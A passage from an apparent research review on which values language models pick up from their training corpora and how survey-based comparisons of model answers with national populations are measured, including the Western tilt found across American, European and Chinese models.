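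Partisan writing is also a small part of the total. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, used two language models to sort documents from four pretraining datasets into left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral. On average, 5.4% leaned left or right, and left-leaning documents were 1.66 to 2.55 times as common as right-leaning ones. In a test on American news articles, the method missed 41% of the left-leaning ones and 25% of the right-leaning ones, so the true shares may be somewhat higher. Most partisan writing isn't extreme, either; an article arguing for a lower sales tax, for example, counts as right-leaning.

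Extreme speech is harder to count. In *What's in the Box?* (2021), Luccioni and Viviano ran several hate-speech detectors over a sample of Common Crawl, which flagged very roughly one page in twenty. Detectors of that period were crude, and developers remove some of these pages before training. At one page in twenty, such pages would be far from typical, but they would still contain a large amount of abuse in a corpus of trillions of tokens.

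### Why hostile text overstates hostility

A few people write much of the hostile text that does get into the training data. The heavy commenters on Naver News are one example, and research on American platforms has found a similar pattern. In *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content* (2025), Lee, Neumann and colleagues asked people what share of Reddit users had ever posted a severely toxic comment. The average guess was 43%, but platform data put the share at about 3%. Correcting this mistake made people feel better and less inclined to think that the country was in moral decline.

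A base model could lead its users into the same mistake. Even if it writes hostile comments exactly as often as they appear in its corpus, users may conclude that people in general are that hostile.

However, people who never post toxic comments aren't necessarily kind, since some may enjoy reading them or may insult their families instead. Bor and Petersen, in *The Psychology of Online Political Hostility* (2022), surveyed Americans and Danes and found that people who were hostile in political discussions online tended to be hostile offline too. The hostile commenters' dislikes seem to be real, and a corpus mainly exaggerates how many such people there are.

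News distorts the picture for a different reason: it reports violence but not its absence. In a city of a million people with ten murders a year, the local paper will report all ten murders, but not the 999,000 people who attacked no one. Readers also click more on bad news. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed experiments in which the website Upworthy had shown different headlines for the same story to different visitors. For a headline of average length, each extra negative word raised the rate of clicks by 2.3%. This result comes from one site known for its emotional headlines, but other publishers who track clicks have the same incentive. A model that learned the frequency of murder from news stories would greatly overestimate how dangerous people are, although the journalists who wrote the stories were mostly against murder.

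Counts of individual words suggest that language as a whole leans positive. In *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias* (2015), Dodds and colleagues collected the most common words in ten languages from 24 sources, such as books, newspapers, social media, song lyrics and web pages. Native speakers rated how happy each word made them feel on a scale from 1 to 9, with 5 as neutral. Positive words outnumbered negative ones in all 24 sources, including the New York Times. Spanish web pages had the highest ratings.

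This pattern, which held across very different languages, is decent evidence against the idea that human writing is mostly bitter, but weak evidence about benevolence. The raters saw each word alone, so "happy" counts as positive even in "I'd be happy never to see those people again". The web also contains a lot of advertising, which is full of cheerful words. And a crowd celebrating the defeat of its enemies could produce very positive text with no goodwill toward outsiders.

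### Depicting cruelty and endorsing it

Counting violent or hostile passages doesn't show what their writers think of the violence. The sentences "The guards beat the prisoner, and a court jailed them for it" and "The guards beat the prisoner, and he had it coming" describe the same act and share most of their words, but express opposite values.

Two example passages from Johnson and colleagues show this in real data. One is a court report from Norwich about a woman who punched another in the face. She was found guilty after a doorman described what he had seen, so the passage is also about a community that punishes violence. The other is a Reddit post by someone who suffered abuse and violence as a child and explains that healing meant forgiving the woman responsible. A count of hostile content might well include both, although the second is mainly about forgiveness.

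Automatic filters have this problem too. Parmar and colleagues found that pages on what they call sensitive subjects were among the most likely to be well written, but their classifier also gave these pages a high probability of being toxic. Most were news articles on subjects such as war and protests. When Parmar and colleagues used the toxicity labels to decide how much of each kind of page to train on, the average score on a set of language tests fell from 56.8 to 55.0 in one version and 53.6 in another. These tests don't measure values, but a filter that can't distinguish a report of a massacre from a call for one will remove some text in which people explain why massacres are wrong.

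Fiction makes the distinction sharper, because writers invent cruelty to tell a story about it. The best evidence on how they portray it is *Hierarchy in the Library* (2008), in which John A. Johnson, Joseph Carroll and two other researchers asked 519 people about 435 characters from 201 British novels, mostly from the nineteenth century. Readers said whether each character was a protagonist, an antagonist or a minor figure, and rated the character's motives and personality. Antagonists wanted social dominance and almost nothing else. Protagonists tended to be cooperative and affectionate, and readers liked them. These novels therefore contain many domineering characters whom readers are meant to dislike.

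These novels are also canonical works from one country and period. War stories, revenge thrillers and amateur erotica may reward different traits, and there is no comparable survey of the fiction in a modern corpus. A cooperative hero can also be cruel to outsiders. In many adventure stories, the hero would die for his companions but kills dozens of enemy soldiers with no concern for who they are. A reader could still rate him as loyal, warm and generous, and a model that learned from him would learn to care only about its own group as well as to be brave.

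Training penalizes a model equally for mispredicting the narrator's words and the poisoner's in a story, so the model has to learn to write both. The author's disapproval of the poisoner doesn't prevent this, but it can teach the model the contexts in which such a character appears. Poisoners hide what they are doing, other characters fear them, and the story usually ends badly for them. A base model could then write a convincing poisoner when a story calls for one, but rarely produce one in an ordinary conversation between a customer and a librarian.

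The effect of fiction therefore depends heavily on context. If post-training selects a persona close to the librarian, fictional villains may do little harm, although usable directions for evil appeared very early in OLMo-3's pretraining. Stories about AI are a special case because the Assistant is an AI and might take after the AIs in them.

### Labelling text by the values it endorses

Wettig and colleagues label topics and formats, Johnson and colleagues label features of storytelling, and Parmar and colleagues label quality and toxicity. None of these counts measures what share of a corpus endorses kindness to strangers, loyalty to one's own group or contempt for outsiders.

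The study by Ceron and colleagues comes closest, because it also records what documents support. They used a language model to judge whether each partisan document supported or opposed eight broad policies, including an expanded welfare state, tougher law and order, and restrictions on migration. For each policy they then calculated

stance = (S − O) / (S + O)

where S is the number of documents in support and O the number opposed. If 60 documents support a policy and 40 oppose it, the stance is 0.2. They compared these scores with the stances of models trained on the same data, and found a correlation of 0.88 across the eight issues. The match was already present in most of the base models. This suggests that models pick up the balance of opinion in their corpora, and not only the range of opinions. But it is a correlation over just eight issues, and Ceron and colleagues did not change the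 data to see whether the models changed with it.

People can take the same stance on a policy because of different values. One writer may support free childcare because she worries about exhausted parents, and another because he wants his own ethnic group to have more children. Both count as support for the welfare state. Migration is the issue most closely connected to the treatment of outsiders, but a writer can oppose even that out of concern for the countries that lose their doctors.

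Some researchers label values directly, but on a much smaller scale. *ValuesML* is a collection of around 3,000 news articles and political manifestos in which human annotators marked which of 19 values each sentence expresses. The list of values was developed by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz and includes caring for those close to oneself, concern for all people, and power over others. *Human Values in a Single Sentence* (2026) describes an English version with 74,231 sentences, about half of which express at least one value. Nearly 90% of its documents are news articles, so it is a poor sample of a corpus in which blogs and product pages are the most common formats.

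The annotators also marked whether each value was attained or constrained. For example, they might label "The council closed the night shelter" as concern for others, constrained. That label doesn't show whether the writer approved of the closure. To find out what a model could learn about benevolence from a corpus, annotators would also have to record whether the writer approves, and whether the people who benefit are the writer's own group or strangers.

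## How a model's survey answers are compared with a population's, and how far to trust them

Many researchers question the finished model rather than label its training text. They give it questions from surveys that people in many countries have answered, then measure whose answers its own resemble. This takes little work and gives precise numbers, but the numbers can depend heavily on how the researchers ask the questions.

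### From a questionnaire to a distribution

Researchers often take questions from the World Values Survey (WVS), which has covered people's views on religion, politics and morality since 1981. Its seventh wave included interviews with more than 1,000 people in each of 66 countries and regions. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) lists some WVS questions, including how much people trust those of another religion or nationality. Researchers usually leave out questions that make little sense for a computer program, such as those about health or income.

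Many studies follow a procedure that Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) set out in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, using 1,498 questions from Pew Research polls of Americans. They gave the model each question with lettered options, recorded the probability it assigned to each letter as the next token, and rescaled these probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose a model gives 0.30 to A, 0.15 to B, 0.04 to C and 0.01 to D, and the remaining 0.50 to other text. Its answers then count as 60% A, 30% B, 8% C and 2% D. The human figures are the shares of respondents who chose each option, weighted to correct for groups that the pollsters over- or undersampled.

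Researchers can't see these probabilities for some commercial models, but they can ask the same question many times and count the answers. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) did this, having each model answer questions from the European Social Survey 20 times. In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) had models write out the percentages. But a model might then give its estimate of public opinion, which could differ from the answer it would give if asked for its own view.

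### Measuring the distance

The usual measure of how far apart two sets of answers are is the Wasserstein distance. Imagine the answers as piles of earth, one on each option. The distance is the least work needed to turn one arrangement into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times the number of steps it travels. For a question with N ordered options, this is

W = Σ |F_m(k) − F_p(k)|, summed over k = 1, …, N − 1

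where F_m(k) is the share of the model's answers at option k or earlier, and F_p(k) is the same share for the population. Dividing W by N − 1, its largest possible value, gives a number between 0 and 1. Santurkar and colleagues subtract this from 1 and average over all questions to get a similarity score.

They chose this measure because the order of the options matters. If everyone in a country trusts their neighbours "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" is closer to them than one that answers "not at all". Some other common measures ignore the order, so they score both models as equally wrong.

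The measure can still mislead. Suppose a question has four ordered options and a model always picks the first. In population A, 40% of people pick the first option, 30% the second, 20% the third and 10% the fourth. In population B, the shares are 70%, 20%, 10% and 0%. Turning the model's answers into A's means moving 30% of them by one step, 20% by two and 10% by three, which comes to 1.0, or 0.33 after dividing by 3. For B the total is 0.4, or 0.13. The model therefore looks much closer to B, although the first option is the most common answer in both populations. A citizen of A who picked the first option would also look closer to B.

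A model whose answers hardly vary will look closer to a homogeneous population that shares its answer than to a divided one. A model that answers at random has the opposite bias, with a distance of 0.17 from A and 0.37 from B. Post-trained models usually vary less than people do, so an assistant is more likely to have the first bias.

Biases like these can easily change a ranking of countries, because the scores are close together. When Liu and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with all 66 countries and regions, the similarity scores ranged only from 0.79 to 0.90.

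### Order, wording and forced choices

Models often respond to the layout of a question as well as its content. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) tested 43 models on 25 questions from the American Community Survey, which covers subjects such as sex, health insurance and employment. All the models tended to choose whichever option was labelled A. To cancel this out, the researchers asked each question with the options in many orders and averaged the results. The base models' answers were then spread almost evenly across the options, whatever the question. For example, most Americans say they haven't given birth in the past year, but the base models were split about equally between yes and no. Post-trained models' answers varied more from question to question, but even GPT-4's were closer to the census than to an equal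 split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

As a result, the models looked most similar to whichever group had the most evenly spread answers. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same pattern with opinion questions from Pew and the WVS. Santurkar and colleagues had reported that base models most resembled Americans who were poorer, politically moderate, and Protestant or Catholic. These groups' answers were the closest to random, so the resemblance may have had nothing to do with who wrote the training data.

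These models are old, and the smallest may have been unable to handle multiple-choice questions. Kang and colleagues found that base models imitate people's turns in a conversation very well, so the random answers may reflect the multiple-choice format more than what the models learned.

Larger and later models are still sensitive to layout. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 180 questions. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for the text of an answer instead of its number. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

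The measured distance between a model and a population also depends on how the model's answers are generated. A program can always take the most probable next token, or it can draw tokens at random according to their probabilities. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, compared the two methods using the mean squared difference between average answers. By this measure, the United States and Britain are 0.009 apart, and Germany and Iran are 0.069 apart. When a small model from the French company Mistral explained its reasoning before answering, random draws put it 0.022 from Americans, about as close as another Western country, while always taking the most probable token put it 0.188 away, more than twice the gap between Germany and Iran.

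Surveys may also force models to take sides when they otherwise wouldn't. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, gave ten models the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements and four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Without pressure to choose, four of the models never gave a usable answer, and the most compliant one did so 76% of the time. In a sample of the unusable answers, 63% contained arguments for both sides. GPT-4 almost never chose an answer even when the researchers tried stronger prompts, including one claiming that they would lose their job and their grandmother would die unless the model chose.

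GPT-3.5 and a Mistral model complied more often, so the researchers compared their forced choices with longer texts, such as a blog post taking a clear stance on the statement. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the 62 statements in multiple choice but mostly disagreed with them in free text. Mistral did the same with 23. Neither model switched from disagreeing in multiple choice to agreeing in free text on any statement, which suggests that at least one of the formats pushes models toward agreeing or disagreeing regardless of the subject. Small changes in wording also changed the answers. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view".

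Forced choices are particularly risky in tests of whether a model values some people more than others, because a model with a tiny preference or none can look strongly biased if it has no way to answer that it is indifferent. In a study by Mazeika and colleagues, models had to choose between outcomes such as saving ten lives in the United States and saving ten in Nigeria. Khan and colleagues report that the study's high-level findings did not replicate when models could also answer that they were indifferent.

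### Opinions that go together

Comparing answers one question at a time can also hide differences in which views people hold together. Suppose half of a country wants religion to have more influence and mothers of young children to stay at home, and the other half wants neither. A model that answers each question by coin toss matches the country on both, with 50% in favour, but half of the people it simulates hold a combination of views that nobody in the country holds.

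Two papers from early 2026 found mismatches of this kind. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) had Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, answer 193 WVS questions as a member of each of ten groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives. In one version they described the group in the prompt, and in another they used copies of the model that other researchers had fine-tuned on Reddit posts from each group. They then calculated which answers tend to rise and fall together from one group to the next. The model's pattern correlated with the human pattern at 0.16 in the first version and 0.09 in the second, while the patterns from two random halves of the human sample correlated at 0.999. Yet the fine-tuned copies matched people better on individual questions, so a researcher who compared only those would have chosen the version with the worse pattern.

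Libovický studied simulated individuals instead of groups. He had each model answer the whole questionnaire in one conversation, treated each conversation as a respondent, and calculated how strongly the answers to each pair of questions correlated across respondents. Human populations differed from each other by 0.64 to 0.95 on his measure, while models differed from people by 1.1 to 2.1. The Mistral setup that came within 0.022 of Americans' average answers was 1.62 away on this measure. Its answers were too strongly correlated with each other. Asking every question in one conversation may have contributed to this, since a model can see its earlier answers, though human respondents presumably remember theirs too.

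All the models in these two papers were small, and larger ones may do better. But the problem matters for benevolence, because very different populations can produce the same averages. Suppose 60% of a model's answers support helping the poor and 60% support taking in refugees. The model might be simulating personas of whom 60% support both, or personas of whom 40% would help only the poor, 40% only refugees, and 20% both.

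### Better ways of asking

Researchers can reduce the effect of wording by averaging a model's answers over many versions of a question. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) pools answers to 6 to 20 paraphrases of each WVS question. Some models' answers changed depending on whether "God" had a capital letter or "organisation" had an s or a z, and pooling made the results more stable. Averaging reduces errors that vary between wordings, but it can't remove an error they all share, such as the effect of a forced choice when every paraphrase requires one. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) adds that using more prompts does not show whether a model's answers come from anything like a belief.

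Forced choices take far less computing than free-text answers, which matters in experiments with millions of responses, like those in *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025). The paper also cites evidence that models' political leanings point in the same direction across different tests. These are reasonable defences of forced choices if the aim is only to find the general direction.

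Free text is closer to how people use models, and it was somewhat more stable in the experiments by Röttger and colleagues. GPT-3.5 contradicted itself across prompts on 13 of the 62 statements in free text and 23 in multiple choice. Libovický recommends a compromise in which the model explains its reasoning before giving a number, with at least 100 randomly sampled answers. Most earlier studies used between one and ten. When he sampled answers at random, asking for reasons first brought three of his four models closer to Americans' answers, but it more than doubled the distance for the fourth.

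Cultural consensus theory addresses the problem that averages hide disagreement within a country. Anthropologists use it to estimate a community's shared beliefs when there is no answer key. They first calculate how strongly each pair of respondents agrees across all the questions, then find the single pattern that explains most of this agreement. Each respondent n gets a "competence" score c_n for how closely they follow the pattern. For each question, the consensus answer is

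Σ c_n r_n / Σ c_n

where r_n is respondent n's answer. If three people with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 answer 1, 1 and 4, the consensus is about 1.2, while the simple average is 2. "Competence" here really means conformity, so a thoughtful dissident gets a low score. The method also gives the share of variation that the main pattern explains, which is high when people think alike.

Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, applied this to ten models and to WVS respondents from ten countries. For each country, they asked every model to answer using six prompts, then treated the 60 sets of answers as a community. The table gives averages over the ten countries for five of the paper's twelve subjects. The last column is positive where the models agree with each other more than people do.

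| Subject | Consensus answers that match | Strength of models' consensus minus people's |
|---|---|---|
| Religious values | 90% | +0.17 |
| Corruption | 84% | +0.17 |
| Migration | 45% | +0.10 |
| Science and technology | 42% | +0.18 |
| Happiness and well-being | 40% | −0.17 |

On religion, the models usually gave the right consensus answer but exaggerated how widely people share it. On science and technology, they mostly agreed with each other on the wrong answers. They also did poorly on migration, the subject closest to how people treat outsiders. In the five more ethnically diverse countries, only 25% of their consensus answers on migration matched the population's.

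Half of the ten models belong to the Qwen family, so some of their agreement may come from being related. The method also only partly solves the problem with populations A and B. Pothugunta and Lalor round each consensus answer to the nearest option. If everyone had equal weight, the consensus would be 2.0 in A and 1.4 in B, which rounds to 1. A model that always picked the first option would then be wrong about A and right about B, even though the first option is the most common answer in both. The method would still show that opinion in A is more divided.

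### Which conclusions survive

The general direction of a model's answers is much more reliable than the model's exact position on a cultural map. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put ten questions to twelve models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers, using 30 prompts that varied in tone and in how they described the respondent, for example as "an average human being" or a world citizen. They then placed the models on the Inglehart-Welzel map, which political scientists use to compare countries. Its two axes run from traditional to secular values, and from survival values, which stress security, to self-expression values, which stress tolerance and personal freedom.

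Changing only the tone moved one model by 2.4 units, a distance comparable to those between countries. For each model and question, Nguyen and Ahmad also compared the variation due to chance and wording with the spread between models. The first was larger in 42% of the 117 cases they could measure.

A ratio above 1 means that one round of questioning is not enough to reliably tell a model apart from the other models, but the answers may still show which countries the models resemble. Suppose every model scored between 8 and 9 on a question where countries range from 2 to 9. The ratio could be high even though the models clearly resembled the highest-scoring countries.

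Two models refused too many questions for the researchers to place them on the map. The other ten, including the Chinese ones, all landed in the self-expression half when the prompt was neutral, and friendly or combative prompts tended to push them further in that direction. The broad finding that models lean toward Western values therefore holds, at least for the models that answer, but rankings of individual models, or of countries with nearly equal scores, are unreliable. Röttger and colleagues similarly found that GPT-3.5 and Mistral stayed in the left-wing, libertarian quarter of the political compass under every wording, but that changing the wording could move a model by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump.

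Random answers could still account for part of the Western lean. On a ten-point question about whether homosexuality is justifiable, a model that answered at random would average 5.5, which is more permissive than the average answer in many countries. Researchers could check for this by plotting a random answerer on the same map.

### Whether stated answers predict behaviour

Even a stable answer might not predict what a model does. Surveys assume that people's answers have some connection to how they behave. A man who says that men should do a fair share of the housework, for example, will probably vote for parties that agree. Libovický warns that this connection is not guaranteed in models. A model could answer that it trusts people of every nationality and still rank a foreign applicant's letter lower. Libovický knows of no existing method for dealing with this problem.

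The blog posts in the study by Röttger and colleagues count as behaviour, because people often ask models to write for them. The models' multiple-choice answers were a poor guide to those posts on about a third of the statements. This result comes from only two models, both now old.

Khan and colleagues tested models' decisions more directly with a simulated hiring task. They had GPT-4o rewrite cover letters in contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist, and asked models which versions they preferred. These preferences also varied with the format of the task, so replacing survey questions with decisions does not by itself make the results stable.

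Post-training could widen the gap between a model's survey answers and its behaviour. A developer can train an assistant to give warm answers about foreigners without changing how it screens tenants or negotiates for a client. Such answers are weak evidence of benevolence unless the model also treats foreigners well when its decisions affect them.

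## Which national populations the models' answers resemble

Most models' survey answers are closest to those of people in rich, mostly Western countries, such as the United States, Germany and the Netherlands. Researchers have found this pattern in American, European and Chinese models, and asking the questions in another language changes it little. But a model's answers can still differ a lot from those of the country they most resemble. Much of the resemblance also comes from questions about sex and family life, and answers to those are weak evidence of how people treat strangers.

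### The first comparisons

In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) asked one of OpenAI's GPT models the questions from the latest WVS wave. They collected 1,000 answers to each question and compared them with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 countries. The model's answers were closest to those from the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group that included Canada, Britain, Australia, Germany and the Netherlands. They were farthest from those from countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

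They also calculated how strongly GPT's answers correlated with each country's average answers. This resemblance was weaker in countries culturally more distant from the United States, according to an existing measure that covered 49 of the countries. The correlation was −0.70, so cultural distance accounts for about half of the variation in resemblance. Resemblance correlated more strongly with income per person (0.85) and about as strongly with the share of people who use the internet (0.69).

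GPT's way of thinking looked Western too. In one test, people are shown three things, such as shampoo, hair and beard, and choose the two that go together. WEIRD people tend to pick hair and beard, because they belong to the same category. People elsewhere more often pick shampoo and hair, because shampoo is used on hair. GPT's choices were closest to those of people from the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. Atari and colleagues also asked GPT how an average person might complete the sentence "I am...". It mostly gave personal characteristics, as WEIRD people do, although most people are not Western, and people in many other societies more often mention their family ties and social roles.

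Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, put ten World Values Survey questions to five GPT models. When the prompt described the respondent only as an average human being, the answers were closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. With GPT-4 and later models, naming a country in the prompt brought the answers closer to that country's for 71% to 81% of countries. For the rest, it made no difference or made the match worse.

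### Chinese models

All of these models came from one American company, OpenAI, so the tilt could have reflected its choices. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, tested ten models from American companies and ten from Chinese ones, including DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Qwen3. Chinese rules require the country's models to embed socialist values, so a difference between the two groups would not have been surprising.

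The models answered two questionnaires. One has 36 statements about moral concerns such as care, loyalty and equality. The other consists of 19 WVS questions about whether actions such as divorce, euthanasia and terrorism can be justified. Haslett and colleagues standardised each respondent's ratings to have an average of zero, then compared every model with every human participant using cosine similarity:

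similarity = Σ m_i h_i / (√Σ m_i² × √Σ h_i²)

where m_i is the model's standardised rating of item i and h_i is the person's. A score of 1 means that the two give the items the same relative ratings, and 0 means that their ratings are unrelated. The measure ignores overall leniency. If a model rates divorce, abortion and bribery at 8, 6 and 4, and a person rates them at 5, 3 and 1, they score 1, because the gaps between the items are the same.

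The models resembled Americans more than Chinese people on both questionnaires. On the WVS questions, the average similarity was about 0.30 higher for Americans, and this gap was only 0.03 smaller for models made in China. On the moral questionnaire, a model's country of origin made no detectable difference. The WVS figures cover only 15 of the 20 models, because the other five refused to answer some questions, such as whether abortion is justifiable.

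On the moral questionnaire, part of the models' apparent resemblance to Americans could come from how varied the Chinese sample was. Even the average Chinese answers were slightly more similar to individual Americans than to individual Chinese participants, which can happen if people in one country disagree more among themselves and are therefore harder to match individually. But Haslett and colleagues found that the lean toward Americans was much stronger in each of the 20 models than in the average Chinese answers. The WVS questions did not have this problem, so they give the cleaner result.

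With only two populations, the study can't show which country the models resemble most. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) covers more countries, testing ten models, including DeepSeek-V3 and models from Alibaba and the French company Mistral, on 63 questions in 11 languages. The models' answers leaned toward those of people in the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan, wherever the models came from. The other seven populations, such as Brazil, India and Iran, were all poorer. Japan's presence among the four suggests that the models lean partly toward rich countries, not just Western ones, which would also fit the strong correlation with income that Atari and colleagues found.

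### Asking in another language or naming a country

Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, tested whether asking a model questions in a country's language brings its answers closer to opinion there. They asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, whether 13 actions can be justified, in the languages that interviewers had used in about 90 countries and territories. The answers varied by language, but they still matched people best in English-speaking and Western European countries.

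The study's design makes a poor fit more likely for some countries. It uses the model's Spanish answers to represent Spain, Mexico, Bolivia and most of the rest of Latin America, whose people do not all agree. Kenya's score depends mainly on the model's English answers, because 86% of the Kenyan interviews were in English. A Kenyan who writes to the model in English would get those answers, but they are a poor test of whether the model has learned anything from Kenyan writing.

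Translations of a question can also differ in meaning. According to *LLMs and Cultural Values*, the German survey describes casual sex as "sexual intercourse with frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships", while the Arabic one asks about sex outside marriage. Germans and Egyptians answered those same versions, so each population can fairly be compared with a model that answers in its language. But if a model gives stricter answers in Arabic than in German, the wording may be the cause rather than the culture.

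Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested newer models on 101 WVS questions, covering seven languages and 13 countries. They compared four kinds of prompt, all in the local language. The first did not mention a country, the second said that the user was from a given country, the third told the model to answer as if it were from there, and the fourth asked it to predict how someone from there would answer.

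For each prompt, they measured how much closer the model came to the local population than its ordinary answer in English:

gain = d(B, H) − d(R, H)

where B is the ordinary English answer, R is the answer to the new prompt, H is the distribution of local people's answers, and d is a distance between 0 and 1. A negative gain means that the prompt moved the model away from the people it was supposed to match.

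| Model | Local language only | User's country named | Model answers as a local | Model predicts a local's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Changing only the language made the fit slightly worse for three of the four models. Asking for a prediction worked best for every model except Claude, for which it did no better than role-play. The improvement was still modest. GPT-5.4's predictions differed from its ordinary answers by 0.261 on average but were only 0.073 closer to the local population's answers, about a fifth of the original distance. Much of the change must have overshot the local population's answers or gone in the wrong direction.

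Earlier experiments disagree about whether naming a country improves the fit more than switching languages. Haslett and colleagues found that both had about equally small effects, roughly 0.04 each on the WVS questions. *LLMs and Cultural Values* found that prompting with a cultural perspective improved the fit more than prompting in a local language, and that doing both worked no better than describing the perspective in English.

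The results from Wedgwood and colleagues suggest that the Western tilt persists, although the study did not rank countries by how closely the models' ordinary answers matched theirs. When GPT-5.4 predicted local answers, it gained an average of 0.114 across the three Arabic-speaking countries and 0.093 in India, but only 0.025 in the United States and 0.010 in Britain. A model has less to gain from a prompt about America if its ordinary answers are already fairly close to those of Americans.

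Most of the gains came from a few well-known differences, above all in religion. GPT-5.4 correctly placed Arab countries well above the world average in religiosity, and China, Canada and Britain well below it. It was less accurate about how much people trust their institutions. Models can also turn such knowledge into caricature. When asked to answer as a Dutch person in the experiments for *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Google's Gemini described its ideal job as leading bicycle tours past windmills, cheese factories and tulip fields. Meta's Llama, answering as a Russian, sometimes began with "Comrade".

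Models built for a particular language did not solve the problem either. When Jais, an Arabic model, was asked to predict the answers of Arab populations, its answers moved slightly further from theirs (a gain of −0.022). YandexGPT in Russian and Airavata in Hindi did better, but GPT-5.4 and Gemini predicted local answers better than both. Jais and YandexGPT have only 8 billion parameters, so their results may reflect weaker abilities more than any failure of local training data.

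### Models that match nobody well

A model's answers can be closer to Dutch answers than to Pakistani ones and still be far from both. Atari and colleagues looked for the main dimensions along which populations differ. GPT was near WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) countries on the two most important dimensions, but unlike any human population on the third and fourth. They concluded that GPT was an outlier whose nearest neighbours were WEIRD countries.

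Wedgwood and colleagues' figures support this less than they seem to. The models' ordinary answers were 0.31 to 0.37 away from the local populations on average, but part of that distance comes from comparing a single answer with a whole population. The 21,008 responses amount to one per question for each model, prompt and country. If 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of people choose a question's four options, in order, the closest single answer is the second option, which is still 0.27 away from the population, so a typical citizen would also look like an outlier by this measure.

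Vicario and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini condemned cheating on taxes, taking bribes, dodging fares and wrongly claiming benefits almost completely in nearly every language, while people in most countries were noticeably more forgiving. People nearly everywhere reject political violence, but in many languages the model rated it near the middle of the scale.

On divorce, abortion, homosexuality and similar subjects, the model's answers clustered around the values typical of WEIRD countries. This clustering is clearer than the direction of the resulting errors, which Vicario and colleagues describe inconsistently. At one point they say the model was more restrictive than people outside the WEIRD countries. But people in WEIRD countries accept these things more than others do, so answers that cluster around WEIRD values should be more permissive than those populations.

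Haslett and colleagues also found that removing the questions about loyalty or authority from the moral questionnaire made the models' answers more similar to those of both Americans and Chinese people. Loyalty here means cooperating with one's own group and competing with others, so this is one of the few results that bear directly on parochialism. It suggests that the models weigh loyalty differently from people of either nationality, though the effect was small.

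*LLMs and Cultural Values* describes the models' answers as fairly neutral on most topics, with progressive positions on a few issues such as social tolerance. Developers have good commercial reasons to want an assistant that condemns tax fraud and avoids taking sides on most other things, so post-training may explain why the models' answers differ from those of every population. That would also fit the persona selection account, in which the Assistant is a specific character rather than an average citizen of any country.

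### Explanations of the Western tilt

One explanation is that Westerners wrote more of the corpus. In *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models*, Kazemi and colleagues (2024) studied 21 country-language pairs, comparing how much text is available online in the language with how well models reproduced the country's WVS answers. The amount of text accounted for 72% of the variation in how well GPT-4 Turbo reproduced the answers, and 44% for the newer GPT-4o.

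These figures are the squares of correlations of about 0.85 and 0.66, and they measure how well the amount of online text predicts a model's accuracy. They do not mean that 72% of GPT-4 Turbo's values came from the web. Languages with a lot of online text tend to be spoken in rich countries, so something else about those countries could explain part of the relationship. Kazemi and colleagues take GPT-4o's lower figure as a sign that its developers used more than crawled text to improve how it handles smaller languages.

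The experiments with prompt language count against the simple explanation that a model's answers resemble those of the people who wrote most of its text in that language. If that were right, one might expect a model to answer more like Egyptians when prompted in Arabic, since Arabic speakers presumably wrote most of the Arabic in its corpus. The amount of text could still explain the resemblance, because a model may learn values mostly from its abundant English text and then express the same values in every language.

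The models also seem to have learned more about other populations than their ordinary answers show. GPT-5.4's answers were much closer to Jordanians' answers when it was asked to predict what a Jordanian would say than when it was asked the same questions in Arabic. It must have learned from its training data, at least roughly, how Jordanians differ from Americans, but it doesn't use that knowledge in its ordinary answers. This would make sense if pretraining taught it about many kinds of people and post-training selected a persona with the opinions of an educated Westerner. But the knowledge could come from what foreigners write about Jordan, in which case we can't infer much from it about how well Jordanian writers are represented in the data.

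Haslett and colleagues suggest how post-training could produce the tilt. Developers commonly train assistants to be helpful, honest and harmless, and avoiding harm is close to what the moral questionnaire calls care. Americans and the models rated the care statements higher than those on any other subject, while Chinese participants gave them average ratings. These statements explained more of the models' resemblance to Americans than any other part of the questionnaire, and the effect was about as strong in Chinese models as in American ones. Training a model to avoid harm could therefore make its answers on this test resemble Americans' answers, even if its developers didn't intend to teach it American values.

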